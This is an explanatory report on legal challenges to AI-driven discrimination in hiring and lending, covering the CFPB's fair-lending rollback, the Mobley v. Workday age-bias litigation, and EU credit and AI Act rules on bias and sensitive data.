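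The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its ECOA rules. Rouzer (2026) states in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the bureau has since eliminated or narrowed three protections. Two civil rights and community groups sued in October 2026 to overturn the changes. Rouzer's employer represents them, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second such case.

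An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue employers under Title VII and the ADEA. Even before the order, the EEOC had not brought a case of its own against an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

### The age claims against Workday

In the best-known private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and says he was rejected for all of them. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The court identified the central issue as whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. To succeed, the plaintiffs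 must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

Workday argued that the ADEA does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view, but Judge Rita Lin rejected it in March 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

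Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected characteristics such as race and age. Even if that is true, the tools could still use proxies for those characteristics. In their amended complaint, the plaintiffs alleged that the tools use medical leave and interruptions in employment, which correlate with illness.

In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that employers' own staff decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. The plaintiffs also reported similar results from 112 employers that had switched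 on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

The court has not ruled on these arguments and will hear them on 9 March 2027. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people often follow a computer's recommendation without checking it, so the point about employers' staff may not settle much. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because without such data they cannot compare how the software treated older and younger applicants, although graduation years might allow an estimate.

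### EU rules on credit and AI

In the EU, a lender who uses length of credit history would have to justify its effect on younger people. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, prohibits discrimination on grounds including age in the conditions for obtaining credit, but allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A lender could point to evidence that the length of credit history predicts repayment among people of the same age.

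The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness as high-risk. Its providers must examine their data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", but Ceccon and colleagues point out that the rules don't define how to do this in practice. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so providers should check the current text for the date that applies to them.

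Article 10(5) of the Act, as passed, lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, withhold it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend this permission to other AI systems.

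EU data protection law does not class age and gender as especially sensitive data. A lender therefore does not need the exception for such data to compare its decisions by age or gender, but it must still have a lawful reason to use age and gender data and collect no more than it needs.
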